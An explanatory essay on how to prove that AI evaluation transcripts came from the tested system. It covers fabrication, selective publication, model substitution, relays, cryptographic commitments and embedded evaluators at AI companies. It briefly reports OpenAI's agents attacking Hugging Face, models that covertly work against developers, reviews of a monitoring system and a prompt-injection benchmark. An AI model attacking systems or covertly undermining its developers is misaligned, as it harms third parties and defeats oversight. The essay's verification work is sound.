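# How to show that an AI evaluation transcript came from the system under test

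## What a transcript must prove, and to whom

In an AI evaluation, someone sends prompts to an AI system and judges the responses, for example on whether they are accurate or would help a person commit a crime. The transcript is the record of the prompts, settings and responses. Many of the strongest models run only on computers that their developers own or rent, and outsiders reach them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over the internet. Outside evaluators therefore don't have a copy of the model, and people who later read the results must decide whether to believe a record of a test they did not watch.

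Suppose an outside evaluator sends 200 prompts to a company's chatbot and reports that ten of the answers were harmful. The provider, the company that runs the chatbot, replies that its system never gave those answers. A regulator, a judge or a newspaper reader then has to decide which of them to believe. The target system of an evaluation is a model together with its settings, filters and system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types. Changing any of these can change the answers.

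### How the record can be false

The first suspect is the evaluator, who could have invented the ten answers or edited real ones, for example by cutting a refusal out of the middle. Selection is harder to spot. An evaluator might put each of the 200 prompts to the chatbot ten times, get ten harmful answers among 2,000, each to a different prompt, and publish only the worst answer to each prompt. Every published answer would be genuine, but the reported rate would be ten times too high. Ordinary chat software makes this easy. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can regenerate answers, edit earlier prompts, delete messages and explore alternative branches, so it is not even clear what the "true" history of a conversation is.

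The provider can be at fault too. Model substitution means serving a different model, or an altered version, under the name of the one requested. A provider might serve a smaller model to save money, or serve a more cautious version to accounts it recognises as evaluators' to look good. It might also substitute a model by accident. If a trial release sent part of the traffic to a new version, the staff who deny that the model gave the ten answers may have checked the wrong version.

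There may also be an intermediary between the evaluator and the provider. In *AEX*, a proposal for attaching signed evidence to API responses, Guan (2026) writes that software between client and model commonly adds default values, rewrites prompts, inserts policy instructions and blanks out parts of the output. The evaluator's copy and the provider's log can then disagree even though both parties are honest. Some intermediaries are resellers with no official link to the developer, and Guan cites an audit in which such services behaved differently from what they claimed.

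### Six claims

"The system said it" is thus several claims at once, and evidence for one may do nothing for another. The table separates them.

| Claim | What the evidence has to show | How it could fail in the 10-of-200 dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The provider's service returned the responses | The evaluator wrote the ten answers |
| Integrity | The transcript gives the prompts and responses exactly as the two sides sent them | The evaluator cut out a refusal, or a gateway rewrote a prompt |
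| Time | The exchange took place when the transcript says it did | The answers came from a version that the provider had withdrawn before the stated date |
| Context | The transcript gives the system prompt, settings, filters and earlier turns that shaped the responses | The evaluator left out an instruction to play a criminal |
| Identity of the model | The model named in the report computed the responses | The provider served another model under the same name |
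| Completeness | The transcript holds every exchange in the evaluation | The evaluator ran 2,000 exchanges and published 200 |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can serve each other, offers the formula Output = Program(Input) for part of this. If "Program" covers the model with all its settings and filters, and "Input" covers everything fed into it, a certificate that the equation holds supports integrity, context and identity for a single exchange. It does not establish time, or completeness, since an evaluator with 2,000 such certificates can still publish only 200 of them. Guan's proposal is narrower. Its signature ties one request to one response, and Guan states that it does not establish which model weights (the numbers learned in training) produced the response or rule out a hidden prompt.

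The proof a transcript needs depends on who must be convinced. The evaluator knows what arrived on its own machine, but not which model sent it. The provider can know which model it ran, but not what the evaluator did to the record before publication. The reader knows neither which model ran nor whether the evaluator changed the record. A court can order a provider to hand over its logs, but a member of the public cannot. Even for a court, the logs help only to the extent that the provider kept them honestly.

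Courts already face this problem with ordinary chat records, and Xing and colleagues describe three American cases. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries as a sign of his intent. The plaintiffs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* submitted whole conversations as evidence of defective products and failures to warn. According to Xing and colleagues, the authenticity of such records depended on seized devices, the assumption that nobody had altered the platform's logs, or later admissions. That may be enough when the police hold the defendant's phone, but an evaluator who publishes a report about somebody else's system has no comparable third party to rely on.

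### The question in 2020 and 2021

Researchers were studying parts of this question before chatbots became a mass product. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to make AI developers' claims "verifiable". They meant falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely, though not mathematically certain. One of their proposals was third-party auditing. Developers have good reasons not to show everything to everyone, including trade secrets, personal data and the risk of misuse, so an independent auditor would get privileged access and check the claims on the public's behalf. The paper relies on reputation, professional incentives and outside oversight to keep the auditor honest.

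Brundage and colleagues described remote attestation, a hardware technique in which a protected secret key signs a measurement of a computer so that a distant party can check, for instance, which version of a program it is running. They also wanted cloud customers to be assured that a provider was not "running a less powerful model than advertised", which is the identity claim in the table from the customer's side.

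*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed standards of truthfulness for AI systems, with some bodies certifying systems before release and others adjudicating complaints about particular statements. Certifiers would need a way to check that the system a developer showed them was the one it later deployed. Evans and colleagues knew of no general way to do this without trusting some part of the remote hardware or software. They suggested occasional audits instead, with severe penalties for a developer caught deploying the wrong system.

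Adjudication instead needed a record of the statement and its context. Evans and colleagues imagined organisations that would probe deployed systems for falsehoods and publish what they found, much like the evaluator in the 10-of-200 dispute. To show whose system a user is dealing with, they suggested in a footnote that a company's AI could sign its statements with a key that only the company holds. Companies have always had that option, but they may not want to sign statements that embarrass them.

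### Why asking again may not settle it

Sending the ten prompts again is not a reliable test, because a language model's output usually depends partly on chance. The same prompt can bring a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Suppose that each of the 200 prompts has an independent 5 per cent chance of drawing a harmful answer. The evaluator should then expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 harmful answers, which is what it reported. If the provider reruns those ten prompts once each, the chance that all ten answers are harmless is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, and in that case an honest evaluator would appear to have fabricated its results.

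Rerunning all 200 prompts is a much better test. If nothing about the system has changed, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is 0.95^200, or roughly 1 in 28,500. Getting about ten harmful answers would support the reported rate, but it would not show that the system gave the ten particular answers in the report. A provider may also offer a setting that reduces randomness, but this helps only if the evaluator used it the first time.

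All of this assumes that the system has stayed the same, which a reader usually cannot check. Providers can change the weights, the system prompt or a filter without changing the model's name. After publication, the provider also knows exactly which prompts caused trouble. A responsible company should block them, but doing so removes the best way to confirm the complaint. When the provider eventually retires the model, outsiders cannot repeat the test unless the weights are public. Even then, they can rerun the model but not necessarily with its original filters and instructions.

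The evidence has to date from the original exchange. The records people usually keep are weak evidence. Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues (2018) observed in *TLS-N* that, for web content generally, screenshots and web caches are either trivial to falsify or require trust in a central party. Xing and colleagues add that anyone can quietly edit exported text, and that a chat platform's sharing link often leads to a page that the platform can change.

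### The cryptographic tools

Better records rely on a few standard tools. Below, m is any piece of data, such as a prompt or a whole transcript, and ‖ means "joined end to end".

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of data:

h = H(m)

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of practically any length into a 32-byte hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and finding a different input with that hash is infeasible. Even an extra space changes the hash, and software often reorders or reformats data without changing its meaning, so Guan's design puts each request and response into a standard form before hashing it.

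A **commitment** is a published value that fixes data without showing it:

c = H(m ‖ r)

Here r is a long random number that the author keeps secret until revealing m. Without r, a short message would be easy to guess from its commitment. For example, if the evaluator published only the hash of its count of harmful answers, anyone could hash the 201 possible counts from 0 to 200 and see which one matched. A commitment shows that m has not changed since c appeared, but it doesn't show that m was true, because an evaluator can just as easily commit to an invented transcript.

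A **digital signature** requires a pair of keys, a private one (sk) for signing and a public one (pk) for checking:

s = Sign(sk, m), and anyone can test whether Verify(pk, m, s) = yes

A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with a single shared key k, which is used to compute a tag t = MAC(k, m) for a message m. It is fast, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so a tag can convince only the two holders of the key.

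A **nonce** is a fresh random number n that the client puts into its request and the server includes in what it signs:

s = Sign(sk, n ‖ prompt ‖ response)

Without the nonce n, somebody could pass off last year's signed answer as today's. The protection works only if the checker compares the returned nonce with the one it sent and rejects any nonce it has received before.

A **transparency log** is a public record that accepts new entries and does not let anyone alter old ones unnoticed. It usually rests on a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value R remains. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄:

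R = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

The log's operator signs and publishes R. To show that one entry is in a log of 200, the operator supplies about eight hashes, enough to recompute R from that entry. The operator can also show that a later version of the log contains everything in an earlier one. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use. Xing and colleagues object that a public log like this suits private chats badly because it cannot represent deletions and exposes too much. The objection is weaker for an evaluation, since the log need hold only commitments. Being unable to delete entries is also useful if the concern is that an evaluator might remove 1,800 dull answers, though it does not help if the evaluator never enters them.

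### Why an HTTPS connection leaves no proof for others

Traffic to an AI service normally runs over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and HTTPS gets its protection from a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). The evaluator's software checks the provider's certificate when it connects. One might expect a recording of the connection to settle the question of origin, then, and it does not. Rescorla, in *RFC 9846*, sets out the current standard for TLS 1.3, and *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) gives the key exchange in compact notation. A full connection goes like this:

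1. The client, here the evaluator's computer, picks a secret number x and sends the public value X = g^x along with a nonce. The server picks its own secret y and returns Y = g^y.
2. Each side combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both arrive at g^xy. An eavesdropper who sees X and Y cannot compute it. From g^xy and the messages so far, both sides derive the same traffic keys.
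3. The server sends its certificate, which ties a public key to its web address, and signs the handshake: s = Sign(sk, handshake). The handshake includes X and Y, so the client knows that it has exchanged keys with the holder of the certificate and not with an impostor.
4. Prompts and responses now travel in separate records, which the sender encrypts and authenticates with a traffic key: record = Enc(k, response). The server's signature does not extend to them.

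The problem is in step 4, because the evaluator's computer must hold k to read the response. It can therefore compute Enc(k, sentence) for any sentence and put the result into the recording in place of the real record. A reader who checks the file will still find a genuine certificate, a genuine signature on the handshake and a record that decrypts correctly. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) states that the client can forge arbitrary session data. TLS uses a different key for each direction of traffic, but both sides hold both keys, so this does not prevent the forgery.

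HTTPS is still safe for the evaluator. Only the evaluator and the server hold k, and the evaluator knows it did not write the response, so the response must have come from the server. A reader cannot rely on this reasoning, because they cannot rule out that the evaluator wrote the response. The reader can verify the signature from step 3, but it shows only that the server took part in a handshake with those values. If the evaluator went through a reseller, the certificate is the reseller's, so even the evaluator can be certain only that the response came from the reseller.

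The provider can't prove its account of the exchange either. *PDFS* (2018), a design for feeding web data to programs on a blockchain, notes that TLS was not built for non-repudiation, the property that stops a party from later denying what it sent. It adds that neither client nor server can prove to an outsider what passed between them. If the evaluator produces a log with ten harmful answers and the provider produces one with ten harmless answers, neither has proved what the system sent.

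A provider could close the gap by signing its responses, though Zhang and colleagues warn that this lets the provider decide what anyone can prove. If the provider doesn't sign, someone else has to keep the evaluator from holding the keys alone. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes one such scheme, in which a notary helps run the client's side of the connection and signs the data without reading it.

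## Published records, embedded evaluators and trusted relays

The simplest evidence about a transcript is somebody's word. The evaluator can publish its records, the provider can say what its own logs contain, an outsider can check in person at the provider's offices, or a relay operator can carry the traffic between evaluator and provider and keep a copy. None of this is proof to a reader who suspects the source of lying, but the sources differ in how easily they could lie and what they would gain.

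### What evaluators publish

Evaluators differ widely in how much they disclose. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, attributes this to the different positions and interests of developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, has published reports separately from the developers' so that readers get its findings first-hand. The fullest kind of disclosure is the run log, a file containing each task's prompt, the model's responses, any commands the model ran and their output.

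In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, described how published logs can help outsiders check benchmark results. Its example was SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents, models that work through a task by running commands, repair real faults in open-source software. Each task gives the agent a copy of a project's code. Some copies included a git history, the project's record of changes, that contained the human programmers' later repair, so an agent could look up the answer. The SWE-bench repository already hosted logs for entries on its leaderboard. Once people knew about the loophole, outsiders could use those logs to assess how far it had affected the results, which they could not have done from the scores alone.

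CAISI's staff also learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that their own test setup was different. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, with internet access, while the other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a preferred setting. In terms of the six claims, the transcripts supplied missing context.

Agent logs can be too long for people to read in full, so evaluators increasingly use AI models to search them. CAISI combines the verdicts of several reviewer models and has people check the passages the models flag. It contributed lessons from this work to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* mentions Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching logs with AI models. For evaluators who can't publish everything, CAISI suggests publishing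 a representative subset of tasks, or at least the test settings and the method of review. However, evaluators who choose the subset themselves can choose a flattering one.

None of this shows where the responses came from. Outsiders can rerun many of the commands in an agent's log and check whether they give the recorded output, which makes it harder to invent a whole log. But a dishonest evaluator could do the task with another model, or by hand, and put the target system's name on the log, and the commands would still give the recorded output.

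Share links are a little harder for an evaluator to fake. Some chat products let a user publish a conversation as a page on the provider's own website, and the evaluator cannot simply type a harmful answer into that page. The provider can still change the page, as Xing and colleagues pointed out, and it may leave out abandoned branches or the user's standing instructions. Evaluators who send hundreds of prompts usually use the API, which may not offer share links.

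### What the provider's logs are worth

A provider normally keeps some record of the requests it serves, and many providers also return an identifier with each response. An evaluator that saves these identifiers can narrow a dispute considerably. In the 10-of-200 case, the provider would have ten specific entries to look up, and a court would know which ten to demand.

If the provider confirms the ten answers, a reader can usually stop there, because the provider has admitted something against its own interest. A denial is harder to weigh. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent confident that the answers are genuine, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the provider would always deny invented answers and would deny genuine ones half the time, through bad faith or because its staff looked up the wrong version. The denial halves the odds:

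4 × 0.5 = 2, or 2 to 1

The reader should still be about 67 per cent confident. If the provider wrongly denied genuine answers only one time in twenty, the odds would fall to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, and the reader's confidence to about 17 per cent. So the value of the denial depends almost entirely on how honest and careful the provider is, and outsiders have little evidence about either.

Sometimes the provider cannot confirm where a transcript came from, because it may have deleted the prompts and responses after a fixed period or agreed with a customer not to keep them. Even a complete log may record only the name the service used to route the request, and somebody would still have to check which weights were running under that name that day.

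### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who could read the logs would not need the provider's description of them, but outside assessors have seldom had that access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers who grant more access typically do so under individual contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The lead author, Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Some of his many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models, and so have an interest in wider access.

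The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. At level 2, the auditor gets more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. They propose this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An auditor at level 1 may therefore have to accept the company's statement about which model is being tested, even though a suspicious reader would want that statement verified.

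Demand for closer access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint, the version of a model saved shortly before release, could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. In September several heads of AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access", and the companies that signed a White House accord that month pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

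More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluators, that no payment depend on the findings, and that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo is concerned with models that covertly work against their developers, but evaluators could try to check a developer's claim that "the checkpoint you are testing is the one our customers get" in the same way.

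In principle, an embedded evaluator could help a lot in showing where a result came from. It could look up the request identifiers from a disputed transcript, read the deployment records for that day and run the same prompts on the checkpoint in question. It could also test models that no outsider can reach through an API. The contract determines which of these it can do in practice.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to OpenAI's statement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, among other things. Their assignments cover training runs, alignment tests, monitoring and the use of models inside the company, but not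 checking which model answers the public's requests.

The terms also give OpenAI considerable control over what readers will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff get access to a few models, including at least one internal-only model, and to many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies the on-site devices and decides on requests for more access. It may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. But Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will send an unredacted version of its report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

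Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can query intermediate checkpoints. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's rules on disclosure. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally vouches for the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a different model was running on the day of a disputed test, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before telling the public. Without either, it could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

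Evaluators haven't always had that right to describe what is missing. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

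Critics say that OpenAI has gone back on Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Anthropic appears to have gone further by giving six METR researchers what Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* calls employee-level access. A security consultant quoted in that article doubts that six people can audit such a company.

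His doubt has some support from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they themselves rated well below that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

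Even with better records, an embedded evaluator may have to rely on the company's software. It might compare the hash of a weights file with the hash of the file loaded by the public service, but if it does so on the company's machines, the company's software reports both hashes. The evaluator is much better placed than an outsider to notice inconsistencies, and a company would take a serious risk by deceiving it, but a reader still has to trust both of them. The finding can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks.

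### How a relay works

A relay needs no access to the company's offices. It sits between the evaluator and the provider's ordinary API, and a basic version would work like this:

1. The relay's operator opens an account with the provider and keeps the API key, the secret code that gives access to the account. The evaluator gets a login for the relay only.
2. The evaluator sends the relay a prompt with its settings.
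3. The relay opens its own HTTPS connection to the provider, checks the provider's certificate and forwards the request. It can read everything that passes.
4. The relay stores the request, the response and the time, along with the model name and request identifier that the provider returned. If it changed the request on the way, it stores both versions.
5. It gives the exchange the next number in the series, i, and signs a receipt for the evaluator:

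sᵢ = Sign(sk, i ‖ time ‖ H(request) ‖ H(response))

Here H(request) covers the prompt, the settings and the model name. A reader recomputes the hashes from the published transcript and checks the receipts with the relay's public key. If the evaluator has cut a refusal out of an answer, the hash won't match. The reader also checks the receipt numbers for gaps. If an evaluator published only 200 of 2,000 exchanges, the reader would see that 1,800 numbers were missing, as long as the relay numbers each evaluation's exchanges separately and publishes the final count.

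The relay doesn't have to keep the text for this check, since the evaluator publishes it. It can store only hashes, which is safer if, for example, the prompts are about weapons. But the relay then cannot produce the 1,800 missing exchanges if the evaluator refuses to.

The evaluator can no longer forge a response by itself, because it never holds the traffic keys for the connection to the provider. The relay holds those keys, so it could forge a response. Adding a second relay does not solve this. If the evaluator sends the same prompt through two relays separately, the model may well give two different answers, so neither receipt confirms the other. If the traffic passes through both relays in turn, the outer relay receives only what the inner one returns, so it would sign the inner relay's forgery without detecting it.

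A relay also cannot be used to verify which model answered, since it records the name that the provider gives. A provider could most easily substitute a different model for evaluators if the relay carried only evaluations. If the relay also has many ordinary customers, evaluation requests are somewhat harder to single out.

### Who should run it

| Relay | Who could falsify the record | In its favour | Weak point |
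|---|---|---|---|
| Institution, such as a university or standards body | Its staff, or a thief with its signing key | It has little stake in the result, and its staff can testify | The provider may recognise its account |
| Hosted arena | The platform's operator | Users write the prompts, and neither they nor the provider keep the record | The operator decides which models and scores to show |
| Commercial gateway | The company that runs it | Ordinary traffic hides the tests | It may rewrite prompts, and it sells the service it vouches for |
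| Relay in an enclave | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection or exploits a flaw in the code | The operator should be unable to alter the record | The reader must trust the chip maker and have the code checked |

A commercial gateway gives customers access to many models through one account, so it already acts as a relay. Any receipts it issues are the company's own claims about its traffic, but they would still help in a dispute between an evaluator and a provider if the gateway had no reason to favour either. Intermediaries often rewrite requests, so a receipt for the customer's prompt is of limited use unless the gateway also signs the prompt it forwarded.

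A hosted arena can have problems even if every response it stores is accurate. On Chatbot Arena, users submit prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the platform turns the votes into a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the platform had let a few large providers test many variants privately without requiring them to make all of them public. Meta tested as many as 27 private variants in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models. There was also no guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard matched the one available through the provider's API.

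Private testing affects the score as well as the name. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the provider publishes only the highest score, it will on average be about 20 points too high, because the largest of 27 such errors averages about two standard deviations. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the advantage of publishing selectively in simulations and by entering private variants of their own.

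They recommended that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider may test at once, for example to three. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the platform seemed to show one of Cohere's models to users less often than proprietary rivals. That stake is a reason to read their criticism with some care, but their recommendation is sound for any relay. A relay that lets the provider withdraw results still has the completeness problem, because the provider chooses which results stay public.

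Running the relay in an enclave addresses a different risk, that the operator might tamper with the record. The hardware signs an attestation of which relay software is running, and that software creates the signing key inside the enclave, where the operator should be unable to reach it. People can check in advance that the code only forwards, records and signs. Readers then rely less on the operator and more on the hardware. The provider can still use any model to answer the relay's requests.

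A relay cannot record traffic that it did not carry. An evaluator could try 2,000 prompts through an ordinary account, pick out the 200 that drew the worst answers and put only those through the relay, and the receipts would still run from 1 to 200 without a gap.

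## Commitments made before results are known

An evaluator has to see the answers before it can publish only the worst ones. Announcing beforehand exactly which 200 prompts it will send, and how often, would leave it less room to choose, but a provider that read the announcement could prepare for those prompts. A commitment avoids this problem by fixing the plan publicly without revealing it.

### Commit, run, reveal

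Cryptographers call the procedure commit-reveal. In the 10-of-200 evaluation it would go like this:

1. The evaluator writes its plan into a file, m. The plan lists the 200 prompts, the settings, the number of attempts at each prompt and the rule for calling an answer harmful.
2. The evaluator draws a 32-byte random number r, keeps it secret and computes c = H(m ‖ r).
3. It publishes c with a timestamp from somebody else.
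4. It runs the test.
5. It reveals m and r. Anyone can now compute H(m ‖ r) and compare the result with c.

If the evaluator changes even one word of its scoring rule after seeing the answers, the hashes no longer match.

A commitment must be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open c to a different m (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026). With SHA-256, the random value provides hiding, and the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash provides binding. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains this for commitments to a model's parameters.

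The random value r matters most when someone can guess the data. Suppose the evaluator takes its 200 prompts from a public list of 10,000 and commits to each one separately, so that it can reveal some and keep the rest for later tests. Without r, the provider could hash the whole list in a fraction of a second and identify all 200 prompts before the test. With a separate r for each prompt, the provider would have to try up to 2^256 random values for every guess.

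In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) defines a hashmark as a benchmark on a dangerous subject that gives the questions in plain text and the correct answers only as hashes. Developers hash their model's answer and look for a match, so they need to know everything that goes into the hash, and it cannot include a secret value. Bricman mixes in the question, which stops an attacker from using one table of precomputed hashes for every question. An attacker can still guess, however, and a yes-or-no answer takes at most two guesses. Bricman therefore asks for obscure but unambiguous answers and a deliberately slow hash function. One suggested setting takes about a minute per hash on one processor core. An attacker with 1,000 candidate chemicals would need about 17 hours to try them all on one core, but only about a minute on 1,000 cores.

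A hashmark fixes the answer key before the test, but Bricman acknowledges that a developer can still lie about its score. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post that presented *Hashmarks*, trial versions were still to come.

The timestamp in step 3 usually follows the RFC 3161 standard, in which an authority signs the hash together with the time. IETF's *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft standard, points out that this method depends on the authority's private key, its continued operation and its certificates. A timestamp also shows only the latest date the file could have been created. To show that the file is no older than claimed, the evaluator can include in it a number that nobody could have known earlier, such as the latest output of a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times.

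Even an accurate timestamp on the plan doesn't show that the test came later. An evaluator could run the test on Monday, write a plan to suit the results on Tuesday, timestamp the plan and publish everything on Friday. The reader needs separate evidence of when the evaluator sent the requests, such as a relay's receipts or the provider's log.

### What each side can fix

| Who commits, and when | To what | What this prevents | What remains possible |
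|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, before the run | Prompts, settings and number of attempts | Quietly changing the plan to suit the answers | A secret trial run before the commitment |
| Evaluator, before the run | Scoring rule | Widening the definition of "harmful" to raise the count | Generous use of a vague rule |
| Provider, before it sees the prompts | Hashes of the weights, system prompt and filters | Presenting a later version as the one under test | Answering with a different model |
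| Evaluator, after the run | Transcripts | Editing them once the provider objects | Inventing them before committing |
| Provider, after the run | Its log of the same exchanges | Editing the log once it knows which answers caused offence | Keeping a false log from the start |

Evaluators have good reason to keep prompts secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues note that every API call gives the provider the full test question, which it may store and which may end up in training data. But when prompts are secret, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues write in *P4Bench*, the public must trust the organiser to validate the problems, run the test, check the answers and report the scores. A commitment to the prompts and answer key stops the organiser from changing them later, but it doesn't show that they were good to begin with.

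Software for committing to a plan already exists. PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open format for a small file that states the details of a planned evaluation, including the metric, success threshold, dataset hash and random seed. falsify, the program that implements it, hashes the file and can obtain an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in a transparency log. In the example on its project page, a user records a threshold of 0.85 and gets a result of 0.934. If the user then lowers the threshold to 0.80, the program reports tampering, even though the result passes both thresholds. falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* connects the format to Inspect, the evaluation software that the UK AI Security Institute uses. Inspect's logs record what happened but not what the evaluator committed to beforehand.

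A format like this has to be exact to the byte. PRML's developer reports in *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* that Python wrote one millionth as 1.0e-06, JavaScript as 1e-6 and Rust as 0.000001, so the same plan produced three different hashes until the specification set one number format. An evaluator and a provider who hash the same conversation would have a similar problem unless they first agreed on a standard form.

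PRML is still a small project. Its developer wrote all four existing versions of the software. According to its funding appeal on Manifund, a fundraising site, it had no outside funding and no completed paid pilot by the end of August 2026. It also lacked a standard way to tie a plan to evidence from the run. The developer reports that only three of the 29 case studies he read from a Singapore government programme included the rule for a good result, although the programme asks participants to publish their pass criteria. He has an interest in that finding, but he published his judgement of each document. He also reports an assurance firm's objection that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may satisfy the firm's clients, but an outside reader cannot check when the firm wrote its plan.

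Commit-reveal can also lock in a score before the scorer learns something that might bias it. Evaluators often have AI models grade answers, and a grader might favour a developer it recognises. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, built a prototype on a test blockchain in which the grading model commits to its score and a random value before it learns whose answer it has graded. Their evidence for the bias is weak. Of the 36 comparisons in their two summary tables, three were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and chance alone would produce about two. The blockchain enforces only the order of the messages, so it cannot detect whether an operator who already knew whose answer it was ran the grader privately first.

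### Commitments to a model

A provider should commit to its model before it sees the test data. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who sees the data first can build a model that scores above 99 per cent in an audit but below 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind.

A model's hash covers the exact bytes of its files. A provider may run one model in several formats, for example with some weights rounded to save memory, and each format has its own hash. A draft internet standard by Sharif uses a signed record to link the rounded copy to the original. The provider also has to hash the system prompt and filters, because they are part of the target system.

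A hash does not show which model was running, as AgentShield's "Trustless Protocol" illustrates. AgentShield is a benchmark of products that protect AI agents from attacks such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack the agent. The protocol lets a vendor take part without handing over its product. The vendor commits to a hash of its model, and the benchmark authority then reveals a random seed that selects the test cases. The vendor runs them on its own computers and returns the signed results for checking. According to the benchmark's website, this prevents cherry-picking, tampering, model swapping and forgery.

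That claim goes too far. The 537 test cases are public, so a dishonest vendor could prepare the correct output for all of them and pass any random subset. The vendor also runs the test out of sight, so nobody can tell whether the hashed model produced the outputs. AgentGuard is the only one of the leaderboard's seven products marked as tested this way, and it came first with 98.4 points against 87.6 for the runner-up. The benchmark's maintainer, doronp, disclosed on Hacker News that he also runs AgentGuard. He invited others to rerun the tests and published the test cases and scoring code, but those do not let anyone rerun a proprietary product.

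A hash is much more useful if somebody can eventually inspect the model behind it. One proposal would make this possible for released models. The developer would put a hash of each deployed version into the model's public name, so that "Model 4.5" could not change unnoticed from one day to the next. It would also give an identical copy to a third party to hold in escrow, and promise in advance when to release it, for example once openly available models had overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks.

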